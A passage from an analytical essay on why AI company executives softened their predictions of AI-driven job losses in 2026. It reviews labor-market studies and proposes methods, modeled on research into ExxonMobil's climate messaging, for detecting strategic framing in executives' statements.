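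Massenkoff and McCrory took a step in this direction by describing their method before any large effect had appeared and promising to repeat the analysis periodically. They could also commit to publishing on fixed dates and to reporting the hiring of young workers each time, whatever the result. Anthropic's planned $200 million research fund could help too, if outside researchers choose the questions and Anthropic cannot block publication.

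At Harvard, McCrory said he wanted to help Anthropic understand the trade-offs between "public benefit" and commercial interests in its own decisions. An internal team is well placed to do that because it can see product plans and customer data that outsiders can't. But the company would have the most reason to withhold a study showing that a profitable product was putting many people out of work. A public register listing each study when it starts would at least let outsiders notice if the results never appeared.

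## Why did the message change?

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, gave two possible reasons why several AI executives began in mid-2026 to sound more optimistic about jobs. They may have noticed that the labor market was "genuinely not changing (i.e., imploding) as rapidly as they expected". Or they may have realized it was "bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy". PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* quotes both remarks from a July 6 Wall Street Journal article.

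An executive could have noticed both things in the same week. "Bad business" also covers at least four pressures: upcoming stock listings, a hostile public, the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers who wanted growth more than job cuts.

### Five explanations

One explanation is that the executives changed their minds, as forecasters should, when the job losses they expected did not appear. Anyone who had expected office jobs to be vanishing by May 2026 was wrong. ChatGPT had been available for three and a half years by then, and US unemployment was still only a little over 4 percent.

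One explanation is that the companies are preparing to go public. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus on June 1, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* argues that "you do not sell a jobs apocalypse to retail investors". Many of those investors have jobs themselves, and a forecast of mass unemployment makes them think of taxes and regulation that could hurt the shares.

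The companies may also have had a broader, political motive. Noah Smith of Noahpinion summarizes the industry's old sales pitch as a promise to put people and their descendants on welfare forever, and isn't surprised that voters disliked it. Several senators had proposed that federal agencies study nationalizing AI companies, and President Trump was reportedly considering having the White House vet new models. Smith thinks even executives who could accept a government partnership would want good terms, which would be easier to get if the government didn't see them as job killers.

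Smith also suggests that Altman had a competitive motive. As far as outsiders could tell, Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in revenue and valuation. Amodei was the most vocal in predicting that AI would replace people, so OpenAI could present itself as the company whose AI helps you do your job.

Customers may also have influenced the message. *‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (Bellan, 2026) covers the 1 percent of US firms that spend the most on AI. They spend $90,000 a year per employee on it, though not yet more than they spend on staff. AI at that price is hard to sell as a way to save on wages, and easier to sell to a company that expects each employee to bring in much more revenue.

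These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When the message should change | Who should change | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labor market held up | After surprising data | People who had expected early losses | Optimism lasts unless the data get worse |
| Listings were near | In the months before a share sale | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, but not companies already listed | Warnings return once the shares are sold |
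| The public turned hostile | As polls and political threats worsen | Every large AI company, while existing optimists get louder | Optimism lasts as long as the hostility; warnings may continue in private |
| OpenAI and Anthropic were competing | After Anthropic moved ahead | Mainly OpenAI | The contrast fades if Anthropic changes its message or falls behind |
| Customers wanted growth | As employers' plans change | Companies that sell AI to employers; Meta less so | Talk of savings returns if AI gets cheap and reliable enough |

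### What the employment data showed by May 2026

Most of the reassuring evidence predates the executives' softer message. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab measured how fast the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and compared this with the years after computers and the internet arrived. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reports that the mix changed only slightly faster than it did then, and that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The researchers concede that they could miss small effects, but they would notice very large ones. The lab's later data, through March 2026, still showed no significant effect, according to Rogelberg.

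There were also signs of actual job displacement. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for changes at each employer. In February 2026, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* noted that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had been losing jobs since late 2022, although the economy was growing.

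An executive who was paying attention therefore had good reason in May to lower a forecast of 20 percent unemployment, but much less reason to relax about entry-level office jobs.

### What researchers have found since

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) is the most encouraging study. It matched the AI spending of 21,559 US firms, recorded by the payments company Ramp, with staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and the study compared adopters with firms that adopted later. Among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, headcount was about 10 percent higher over the next two years, and entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

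But adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, and most of the gains were at information firms. If a software company grows by taking customers from a rival, the study counts the jobs it adds but may miss the ones its rival loses. Kharazian and colleagues published on June 30, so their results can't have persuaded Amodei, Altman or Suleyman, who had all softened their message by June 8.

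In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with payroll records through June, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They found no widespread displacement. Since November 2022, employment had grown about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, which Anthropic also found in interviews with its customers.

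The 19 percent compares employment growth in two groups of occupations and isn't a fall in employment. Young people's employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the others, which makes a relative decline of 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Successive versions of the paper led with 13, 16 and 19 percent, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the first two adjust for changes at each employer and the third doesn't. By the newest measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

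Critics doubt that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

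*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was searching for work. Unemployment among recent graduates hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers or risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but that wider rate hadn't risen significantly either. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but ends up waiting tables is still employed, just not in an AI-exposed occupation.

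In November, the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average.

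The shortfall is about 4.5 percent of the white-collar jobs that the old trend would have produced. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The dates support this explanation, since April 2023 was only a month after GPT-4 came out and few employers could have reorganized their offices around it by then.

Other results from the second half of the year are mixed. Employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs in July, according to Fortune (2026), but by late September the economist Guy Berger saw a recovery gaining momentum (*High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the Yale lab's October 14 update found no clear link between AI use and employment.

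### How far should a forecast for 2030 have moved?

Amodei's forecast of May 2025 ran for up to five years, so one quiet year couldn't refute it. How much it should have lowered somebody's confidence depends on when that person expected the losses to show. Suppose three people each gave the forecast a 50 percent chance in May 2025:

| If the forecast came true, when would the losses become obvious? | Chance in May 2025 | Chance after a quiet year |
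|---|---|---|
| Only in the last two years | 50% | 50% |
| Equally likely in any of the five years | 50% | 44% |
| 80% likely in the first year | 50% | 17% |

In the middle row, a quiet year removes a fifth of the 50 points for the forecast. That leaves 40 points for it and 50 against, so a person who started at 50 percent should now be at 40 out of 90, or 44 percent. By December 2026, after 19 quiet months out of 60, the same person should be at about 41 percent. Someone who started at 80 percent would drop only to 76 percent after the first year.

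For most people, the calm justified a small revision. Altman might be an exception. He says he expected faster job losses, which puts him closer to the bottom row, where a large revision is reasonable. But his February remark that the effect would become "palpable" over the next few years seems to fit the middle row better.

The employment gap for young workers also widened over the past year. If it keeps widening at that pace, it will reach about 36 percent by May 2030, and the actual fall in their employment will be smaller. That is well short of the half that Amodei forecasts, so his forecast will come true only if job losses speed up. He expects them to, because he expects AI to keep improving.

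Why the job market has stayed calm matters more than how long it has been calm. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts participants in this debate by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strongly they expect the economy to create new jobs. By April 2026 it had placed Amodei, Altman and Suleyman among "the alarmed", who expect capable AI within 5 to 10 years and weak job creation. If new jobs are replacing the lost ones, the alarmed have misjudged job creation and have much less reason to worry. If employers have barely started using AI, the losses may only be delayed.

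Much of the evidence suggests that employers have barely started to adopt AI. Kharazian and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that only 17 to 20 percent of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Surveys of executives give much higher numbers, but *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 734 executives, describes adoption at most firms as shallow and consisting mostly of subscriptions. Buying chatbot subscriptions for staff doesn't test whether a company can operate without them.

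The labor market explanation for the softer message fits Altman best, who gave it himself. It fits Suleyman poorly. The Yale lab's evidence of stability was already public when he made his February forecast, and he backed away from the forecast only four months later. The forecast was also about what AI would be able to do, and unemployment figures can't show much about that. He may have learned inside Microsoft that customers were automating slowly, but he hasn't given that as his reason.

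### Did the listings do it?

The timing alone can't show that the listings changed the message because, as Axios observed, the softening came just before the expected listings and also during a surge of public dislike of AI. Microsoft and Meta are more informative because they were already listed and faced only the second pressure, and Suleyman and Zuckerberg changed their message too. Elon Musk's SpaceX was the first of the three to list, but he isn't known to have changed his message on jobs, though it was already cheerful.

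Amodei is the hardest case for this explanation. His cheerful remarks beside Jamie Dimon fit it, because they came four weeks before Anthropic's confidential filing. But a company trying to keep mass unemployment out of investors' minds would have waited to discuss it, and Amodei and Anthropic both discussed it in June. Days after the filing, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss was a "decent possibility" whatever anyone did. Anthropic also published its plan for unemployment above any past peak, on June 10 according to Digital Applied (2026).

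What investors want is also less clear than The Next Web suggests. Small shareholders may dislike talk of a jobs apocalypse, but Anthropic was reportedly preparing to describe its market as all the work AI models could complete, which is attractive because employers pay so much for that work. The Next Web also argues that the warnings made the technology look impressive and that the optimism makes the listing look attractive. Both may be true, but if a wish to impress investors explains both the warnings and the reassurance, it can't explain why the warnings gave way to reassurance in May.

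If the listings explain the change, warnings should also return once the shares are sold. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and in December Amodei reportedly said that job risks might affect how fast companies deploy AI. That is milder than what he wrote in June, before the listing. OpenAI hasn't listed yet, so it is too early to test the explanation on Altman. If the listing explains his optimism, it should last until OpenAI's shares are trading, perhaps in 2027, and then fade.

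### Voters and politicians

Americans feared losing work to AI well before the executives softened their message. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent feared that AI would cause permanent job losses, according to Briefly, a news digest. Smith wrote in the spring of 2026 that nearly every recent poll showed the public, especially independents, turning strongly against AI. 凤凰网科技 reported that in a later poll by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, about 30 percent of Democrats and half of Republicans wanted the United States to speed up AI innovation as much as possible, compared with 77 percent of technology founders.

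These polls asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. But the gap between founders and voters suggests how executives could talk about replacing workers for so long without noticing how it sounded. If most people around them wanted AI to go faster, a prediction that it would soon do a lawyer's job would have sounded like good news.

AI companies faced a new political threat in the spring, as politicians who might have ignored an unpopular industry discussed whether to inspect its products or take it over. This fits the timing, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all changed their message within about six weeks despite having different products and finances. Fear of job loss alone can't explain the timing, since Suleyman made his boldest forecast six months after the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

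This explanation also fits Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who became harsher about executives who warned of mass job losses. He had never given such a warning himself, so he had no forecast to correct, and Nvidia's shares had already traded for decades. Nvidia's customers are losing public support, which gives him reason enough to speak up, although the calm labor market could also have made him more confident.

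If executives changed their message to calm voters, they might have kept warning about job losses in private. A secondhand report suggests that some did. According to Post Labor Investing, a website that summarizes news about automation, the New York Times reported on May 21 that AI leaders had privately warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that whole categories of jobs could disappear. The summary doesn't name the leaders or date the warnings, so the warnings may have come from people who were saying the same thing in public.

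Amodei again doesn't fit this explanation well. His June essay went to the policymakers a worried company would most want to reassure, and in it he rejected the idea that the industry needed better marketing.

### OpenAI against Anthropic

Altman tried to set himself apart from his rivals. He called AI chief executives "tone-deaf" for saying that AI would take people's jobs, according to Smith. Anthropic's June essay and Chris Olah's speech at the Vatican made the contrast more useful to him.

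But Altman had been moving in this direction since before Anthropic pulled ahead, as his 2024 essay and his public disagreement with Amodei in June 2025 show. The rivalry may have made him more emphatic, and it gave him a reason to advertise an existing disagreement, but it can't be the origin of his view. It also explains little about Zuckerberg or Suleyman. And Amodei made his softer remarks on May 5, before Altman made his, which would have weakened the contrast that OpenAI is supposed to have exploited.

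### What chief executives planned to do with their staff

If customers led AI companies to change their message, the customers' own plans should have changed first. The evidence reporters cited most often is the EY-Parthenon survey. They reported that the share of chief executives expecting major job losses from AI fell from 46 to 20 percent. The last survey took place in March and April, so the whole drop came before Amodei's appearance with Dimon.

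However, the question behind the 20 percent was narrower than the reports suggest. EY-Parthenon's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026) shows that the survey asked how AI would change workforce strategy over three years. Respondents could choose up to two answers from a list that included "Reducing hiring in certain roles", so a chief executive who planned to redesign jobs, retrain staff and hire fewer people had to leave one out. EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026) describes the result as expected reductions in hiring, not major job losses, and dates the 46 percent to 2024.

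Other surveys have produced conflicting results. In March, KPMG found that 9 percent of chief executives of large US companies planned to cut jobs that year because of AI, while 55 percent expected to hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). Two months later, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman found that more than 40 percent of chief executives worldwide planned to cut junior roles over the next one to two years, while only 17 percent planned to increase those roles' share of their workforce. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Poised to Tilt Job Market Leverage Toward Older Workers* (2026) reported that these shares were roughly reversed a year earlier.

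A company can give both answers honestly if it plans to hire more people overall but fewer beginners. That plan would be consistent with a message about growth and with much of Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs.

*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that US executives expected AI to lower headcount by an average of 1.2 percent over three years. Applied to the whole country, that is about 2 million jobs, or roughly a fifth of the extra unemployment needed to reach 10 percent. Expectations like these can also be too high. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about a year before December 2026, 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within 12 months, but only 14 percent later said it had. In an S&P Global survey, more companies said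 AI had reduced their staff over the past year than said it had increased it, a slightly worse result than in the previous survey.

AI wasn't saving customers much yet, which gave them another reason to lose interest in cutting staff. Tech Brew reported that executives across industries found AI was performing below expectations and couldn't easily tell which investments were paying off. A salesman who promises such customers growth has more time to show results than one who promises lower payroll costs.

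This explanation fits the settings of the softer remarks well. Amodei spoke at a briefing for the financial industry, beside the head of a bank, and Altman was talking to the head of another bank. It also fits Andy Jassy's remarks about AI creating jobs. His company sells computing to businesses, and he spoke in February, before the political threats of the spring. It fits Zuckerberg less well, since Meta earns its money mainly from advertising.

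### Which explanations survive for each speaker?

The customer explanation fits Amodei best. He stressed growth to bankers in May and lasting job loss to policymakers in June, with little new employment data in between, so he seems to have held the same beliefs and changed the emphasis for each audience. His wording suggests he may have become somewhat less certain since January, but neither the listing nor public hostility stopped him from talking about job loss.

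Altman probably did change his mind, but only about how soon the losses would come. He had leaned toward optimism since 2024, and if he really expected many entry-level jobs to be gone by May 2026, the data gave him good reason to revise that forecast. The data gave him much less reason to tell people that a jobs apocalypse is unlikely by 2030. Politics, the rivalry with Anthropic and the coming stock market listing all gave him an incentive to claim more than the data supported, and his statements so far don't let us distinguish between these motives.

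Suleyman had no upcoming stock market listing to consider and no new data relevant to his forecast. The most likely reasons for his change are public hostility and Microsoft's need to sell Copilot to the employers of office workers, unless he had seen disappointing results inside the company. For Zuckerberg, the most likely reason is politics. Meta's layoffs may also have contributed, since a chief executive who is laying people off has little to gain from predicting that others will lose their jobs to AI too. Jassy softened his message too early for most of these explanations to apply. The remaining possible reasons are concern about Amazon's customers or the company's own layoffs the month before.

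## How can strategic framing be detected?

Outsiders can't see what an executive believes, so they have to infer strategic framing from patterns that honest belief wouldn't easily produce, such as a speaker telling investors one thing and a union the opposite in the same week. They need a fixed procedure, because a reader who already distrusts Sam Altman or Dario Amodei can quickly find a couple of suspicious quotations from either.

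Choosing a frame isn't suspicious in itself. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI with interviews of 57 people who work in AI. It found that frames help people with ordinary difficulties, such as keeping up with the news, talking to colleagues and family, and deciding who is responsible for what AI does. For example, an engineer may call AI a "tool" at dinner only because her parents will understand the word.

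### A model from the oil industry

The best model for detecting strategic framing comes from research on climate change. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared what ExxonMobil wrote about global warming in private, in scientific papers and in newspaper advertisements. They collected 187 documents, including 36 New York Times "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces).

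They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that warming is real and caused by people, and that it is serious. They also recorded doubts that anyone could solve the problem at a reasonable cost. Some doubt was reasonable in the early years, so they excused doubts about warming in documents from 1990 or earlier and doubts about the human cause in documents from 1995 or earlier, because those were the years when the United Nations' climate panel first reached each conclusion.

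| Type of document | Number | Took a position on the cause | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming | Of all documents, doubted that it is solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

Of the advertorials that took a position on the cause, 81 percent expressed only doubt. One from 1997 called the science "too uncertain" to justify a plan that could hurt the economy, and predicted that cutting emissions would cause "job displacement", among other harms. The advertorials also reached far more people than the peer-reviewed papers. Half of the papers had about 21 citations or fewer, while the newspaper had millions of readers. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public by contributing "quietly to the science and loudly to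 raising doubts about it".

The 80 percent figure for internal documents depends heavily on the decision to excuse early doubt. When that doubt is counted, only 17 percent of the internal documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61 percent both acknowledged and doubted it. The company's scientists were often unsure in private too, but the advertorials presented the doubts and mostly left out the acknowledgment that humans were causing warming.

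### What ExxonMobil objected to

ExxonMobil has fought the study for years, and an AI company could raise most of the same objections.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, complained that the researchers had looked at a tiny share of the advertorials, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" that share (InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020)). Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that at most 4 percent of the company's advertorials in the New York Times took any position on climate change, so the relevant set was bound to be small.

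In *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) also reported a further search of 1,448 advertisements, which found 13 more from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on the cause of climate change. Adding these lowered the share expressing only doubt from 81 to 72 percent. Their conclusion still held, but the advertorials they had missed were less likely to express only doubt than the original ones, so Swarup's criticism of the sample had some merit.

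Swarup's better objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Before then, the advertorials came from Mobil and most of the internal documents from Exxon, and a company isn't deceiving anyone just because a competitor's scientists disagree with its advertisements. Supran and Oreskes replied with a 1983 internal Mobil report that discussed how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet, and with advertorials from 2000, in which the merged company still expressed doubt. This evidence answers much of the objection. Their other reply, that the merged company inherited responsibility for both predecessors, may matter in court but doesn't show what anyone at Mobil believed.

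ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study for use in a lawsuit. She objected that the coders weren't "blind" because they knew what the study was testing, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. The coders were mainly the authors, and Oreskes had tweeted two years earlier that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf's fee is a reason to read her review skeptically, but she is right about this, since two coders who share a suspicion can agree and both be wrong. She is also right that counting statements can't show what effect they had on the public.

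### Collecting and coding the statements

To study AI companies in the same way, a researcher should first choose which speakers, dates and kinds of venue to cover, then collect everything within those limits. The set might be every public speech, interview, essay, earnings call and post by the heads of the frontier developers from January 2025 to December 2026. It should include occasions when nobody mentioned jobs, because otherwise the researcher can't tell how often a speaker avoided the subject.

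Famous quotations make a poor sample because journalists pick the most alarming or surprising ones. Companies can also quote selectively. ExxonMobil cited a few sentences from two advertorials to rebut the analysis of all 187 documents. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Oreskes and Supran, 2017) pointed out that the study already included both advertorials.

Keyword searches can also mislead. When Wilfley and colleagues counted words on OpenAI's website, "policy" reached its highest total in 2017, with 143 mentions. Most of these referred to the rule by which a machine learning program chooses its next action, rather than to government policy. A search for "jobs" would turn up computing jobs and Steve Jobs, so researchers have to read the results. They should also save copies, because companies revise their websites. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI had changed the label on a 2023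 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

The next step is to code each statement for five things. Here are two statements on which reporters have relied heavily:

| Code | Amodei to Axios, May 2025 | Altman to an Australian bank's chief executive, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Some occupations shrink; unemployment rises | A jobs apocalypse won't happen |
| Probability | None; "could" | "Unlikely", with no number |
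| Time span | One to five years | None quoted |
| Remedy | Warn workers; prepare government; perhaps tax AI companies | None quoted |
| Audience | General readers and lawmakers | Business customers |

Coders should use the date the speaker made the remark, even if a newspaper repeats it a year later, and should mark paraphrases separately from direct quotations. To address Neuendorf's objection, the researcher can hire coders who don't know the hypothesis and give them the statements in random order, without names or dates. Someone else then has to record the audience for each statement. Hiding the speaker won't always work, since a phrase like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" identifies Amodei.

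### Do two coders agree?

Two people should independently code the same random sample of statements. If they often disagree about whether a statement predicts job losses, the definitions are too vague to produce a reliable count.

The percentage of statements on which they agree isn't enough, because two coders who guessed would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

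Here p_o is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Suppose they ask "Does the speaker predict a net loss of jobs?" about each of 100 statements.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

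The two coders agree on 20 + 65 = 85 of the 100 statements, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. By chance, both would say yes to 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percent of the statements and no to 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 percent, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want about 0.8, so these coders should discuss their 15 disagreements, sharpen the definition and try again on new statements.

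Kappa is especially useful for rare codes, and executives rarely state a probability. Suppose both coders find no probability in 94 of the 100 statements, agree that one statement contains a probability, and disagree about the other five. They agree 95 percent of the time, but mostly on statements without a probability, which are easy to recognize. Kappa is only about 0.26 because they agree on just one of the six statements in which either coder found a probability.

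Supran and Oreskes used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two coders. They both coded 36 of the 187 documents and agreed on 93 percent of the passages about whether warming is real and human-caused, with an alpha of 0.84. That is good agreement, but the two coders could still share a bias that alpha can't detect.

### The same speaker before different audiences

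The first test compares what one person tells different audiences within the same month. Few people change their minds about the future of work that quickly, so new evidence is unlikely to explain a contradiction. Supran and Oreskes found that ExxonMobil's papers and advertorials contradicted one another within the same years in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Suppose an AI executive tells investors that the company's product will replace half of a bank's analysts, then tells a union a week later that it will only help analysts do their jobs. Blind coders would mark the first statement as automation and the second as augmentation. This contradiction would be much stronger evidence of strategic framing than if the executive had talked to the investors about costs and to the union about training.

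An honest speaker can also sound different to different audiences, because audiences ask different questions and expect different vocabulary. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of the word "ethics" in 3.8 percent of OpenAI's web articles and 17.2 percent of its research publications. The gap could mean that OpenAI hides its ethical worries from the public, or it could reflect who writes and reads the publications. Outside researchers co-wrote 13 of the 30 that the team studied closely, and academic readers expect at least some mention of ethics. Word counts are also an imperfect measure of ethical worry, since the web article that used the word most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it.

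Researchers can partly rule out innocent explanations for an omission by comparing answers to the same question and by checking whether the speaker also omits a second subject. If an executive leaves out both unemployment and cyberattacks when speaking to bankers, the talk may just have been shorter. If the executive leaves out only unemployment, the omission is more suspicious.

OpenAI's 2026 study of jobs and its web summary are the closest match in AI to ExxonMobil's papers and advertorials. "Declining employment" in the study became "likely to reorganize" in the summary. Both describe the same research, so the change can't be due to new evidence, but it might be due to careless editing.

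### Words against costly acts

The second test is whether a company spends its money as if its statements were true. Because almost any decision can look hypocritical afterwards, the researcher should write down in advance what the company would do if it believed its forecast and what it would do if it didn't.

An AI company's pricing can help show whether it believes what it says about jobs. Suppose a company says that its customers will keep their staff, and it charges $30 a month for each employee who uses its product. A customer with 1,000 employees pays $360,000 a year. If that customer dismisses half of its staff, the AI company loses $180,000 a year, so it has a small financial stake in its statement being true. If the company switches to charging for each completed task, it no longer loses money when the customer cuts jobs. It may have switched because it privately expects those cuts.

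But the company may also have switched because it has to pay for the computing power each task uses. Other acts are just as ambiguous. A fast-growing company that expects AI to replace software engineers may still hire more of them this year. An executive who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of mass unemployment can sincerely warn about it while planning for the more likely case that it won't happen. And a company may fear job losses but sell the product anyway because it expects competitors to sell theirs if it stops.

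This test is therefore most useful for acts that are expensive, are hard to reverse and have few other explanations. One example would be a company paying laid-off workers from its own funds.

### Timing against pressure and evidence

For the third test, the researcher makes a calendar of everything that might have changed the message. It separates pressures, such as stock listings, hearings, hostile polls and a rival's success, from new evidence, such as employment figures and studies. The researcher dates each item by when the speaker could first have known about it.

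Timing is most revealing when pressure and evidence point in opposite directions, as they did for ExxonMobil. In 1995, the UN climate panel concluded that people were affecting the climate. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate emission cuts in Kyoto, nine of the company's advertorials expressed doubt, by Supran and Oreskes's count.

When AI executives softened their message in mid-2026, they had commercial reasons to do so, but the fairly calm labor market also supported a softer message. An honest forecaster and a strategic one could therefore have said the same thing. A planned stock market listing can also change what executives say without any intent to mislead. US securities law limits how a company may promote itself before selling shares, and its lawyers may cut every bold forecast, including optimistic ones.

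Bayes' rule shows how little the timing adds. The following numbers are invented. Before looking at the dates, a reader thinks it equally likely that an executive is strategic or sincere. The reader estimates that a strategic executive has an 80 percent chance of softening the message before a listing, and a sincere one a 50 percent chance. The executive then softens it. The chance that the executive is strategic is now:

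(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

In other words, out of 100 strategic and 100 sincere executives, 80 and 50 would soften their message. Of those 130, 80 are strategic, or 62 percent. The reader has gone from no idea to a mild suspicion, and even that depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the executive is strategic |
|---|---|
| As above | 62% |
| Good employment data lead 70% of sincere executives to soften, instead of 50% | 53% |
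| The reader starts at 20% instead of 50% | 29% |
| The executive keeps warning despite the listing | 29% |

Executives read the same employment reports and polls, so when several of them soften their message, their changes may not be separate evidence that the industry is being strategic. If one report persuaded three executives, the second and third changes add almost no evidence to the first. In that case, counting all three separately would raise the estimated chance that the industry is being strategic to about 80 percent, which would be too high.

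A good comparison of what executives tell different audiences would provide more evidence. Suppose that 60 percent of strategic executives contradict themselves before different audiences in the same month, but only 10 percent of sincere ones do. One such contradiction would raise the reader's estimate that an executive is strategic from 62 to about 91 percent, if the contradiction is independent of the timing.

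### Forecasts against outcomes

The fourth test compares forecasts with what happened. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes did this in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) for 16 temperature projections that ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. They found that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, meaning they matched later temperatures within the margin of uncertainty. On average, the scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government researchers, yet the company publicly disparaged climate models.

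They also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of simply assuming that nothing will change. For a single number, it is:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of assuming no change)

ExxonMobil's projections had average skill scores of 67 to 75 percent. A similar test for jobs could treat the lower end of Amodei's 2025 unemployment range as a forecast of 10 percent in 2030, and compare it with a forecast that unemployment stays at 4 percent. If unemployment turns out to be 8 percent, Amodei is off by 2 points and the other forecast by 4, so his skill score is 50 percent. If it is 5 percent, he is off by 5 points and the other forecast by 1, so his score is minus 400 percent. This is a little unfair to him, because a proper score would need a probability and he gave none.

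A forecast can also fail because one of its assumptions was wrong. A climate model may describe the atmosphere correctly but start from a bad guess about future emissions. Supran and colleagues therefore also measured how much warming each model projected for a given increase in the heat the atmosphere traps. A researcher could similarly measure how many jobs disappeared for a given amount of AI use. That would help check Altman's statement that OpenAI's leaders were right about the technology and wrong about its effect on office work.

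A bad score shows only that the speaker was wrong. Honest people make bad forecasts, and a warning can fail to come true because governments and employers acted on it. Errors that always favor the speaker's company are more suspicious, though people who build AI may sincerely overestimate it. The ExxonMobil result is so damaging because researchers could score the company's private forecasts and found them accurate, while the company told the public that such projections weren't reliable.

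### What researchers have done with AI companies so far

No one has yet published a study of AI companies and jobs comparable to the ExxonMobil one. The two closest studies show how much the findings depend on which statements are collected.

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) examines whether optimistic posts about AI and work get more attention than posts about its harm to workers. In late May 2026, Bose collected 61 posts from accounts labeled "capital", such as Altman's, and 35 from accounts labeled "labour". On average, the capital posts got 3.12 times as much engagement, measured as a weighted total of likes, reposts and quotes.

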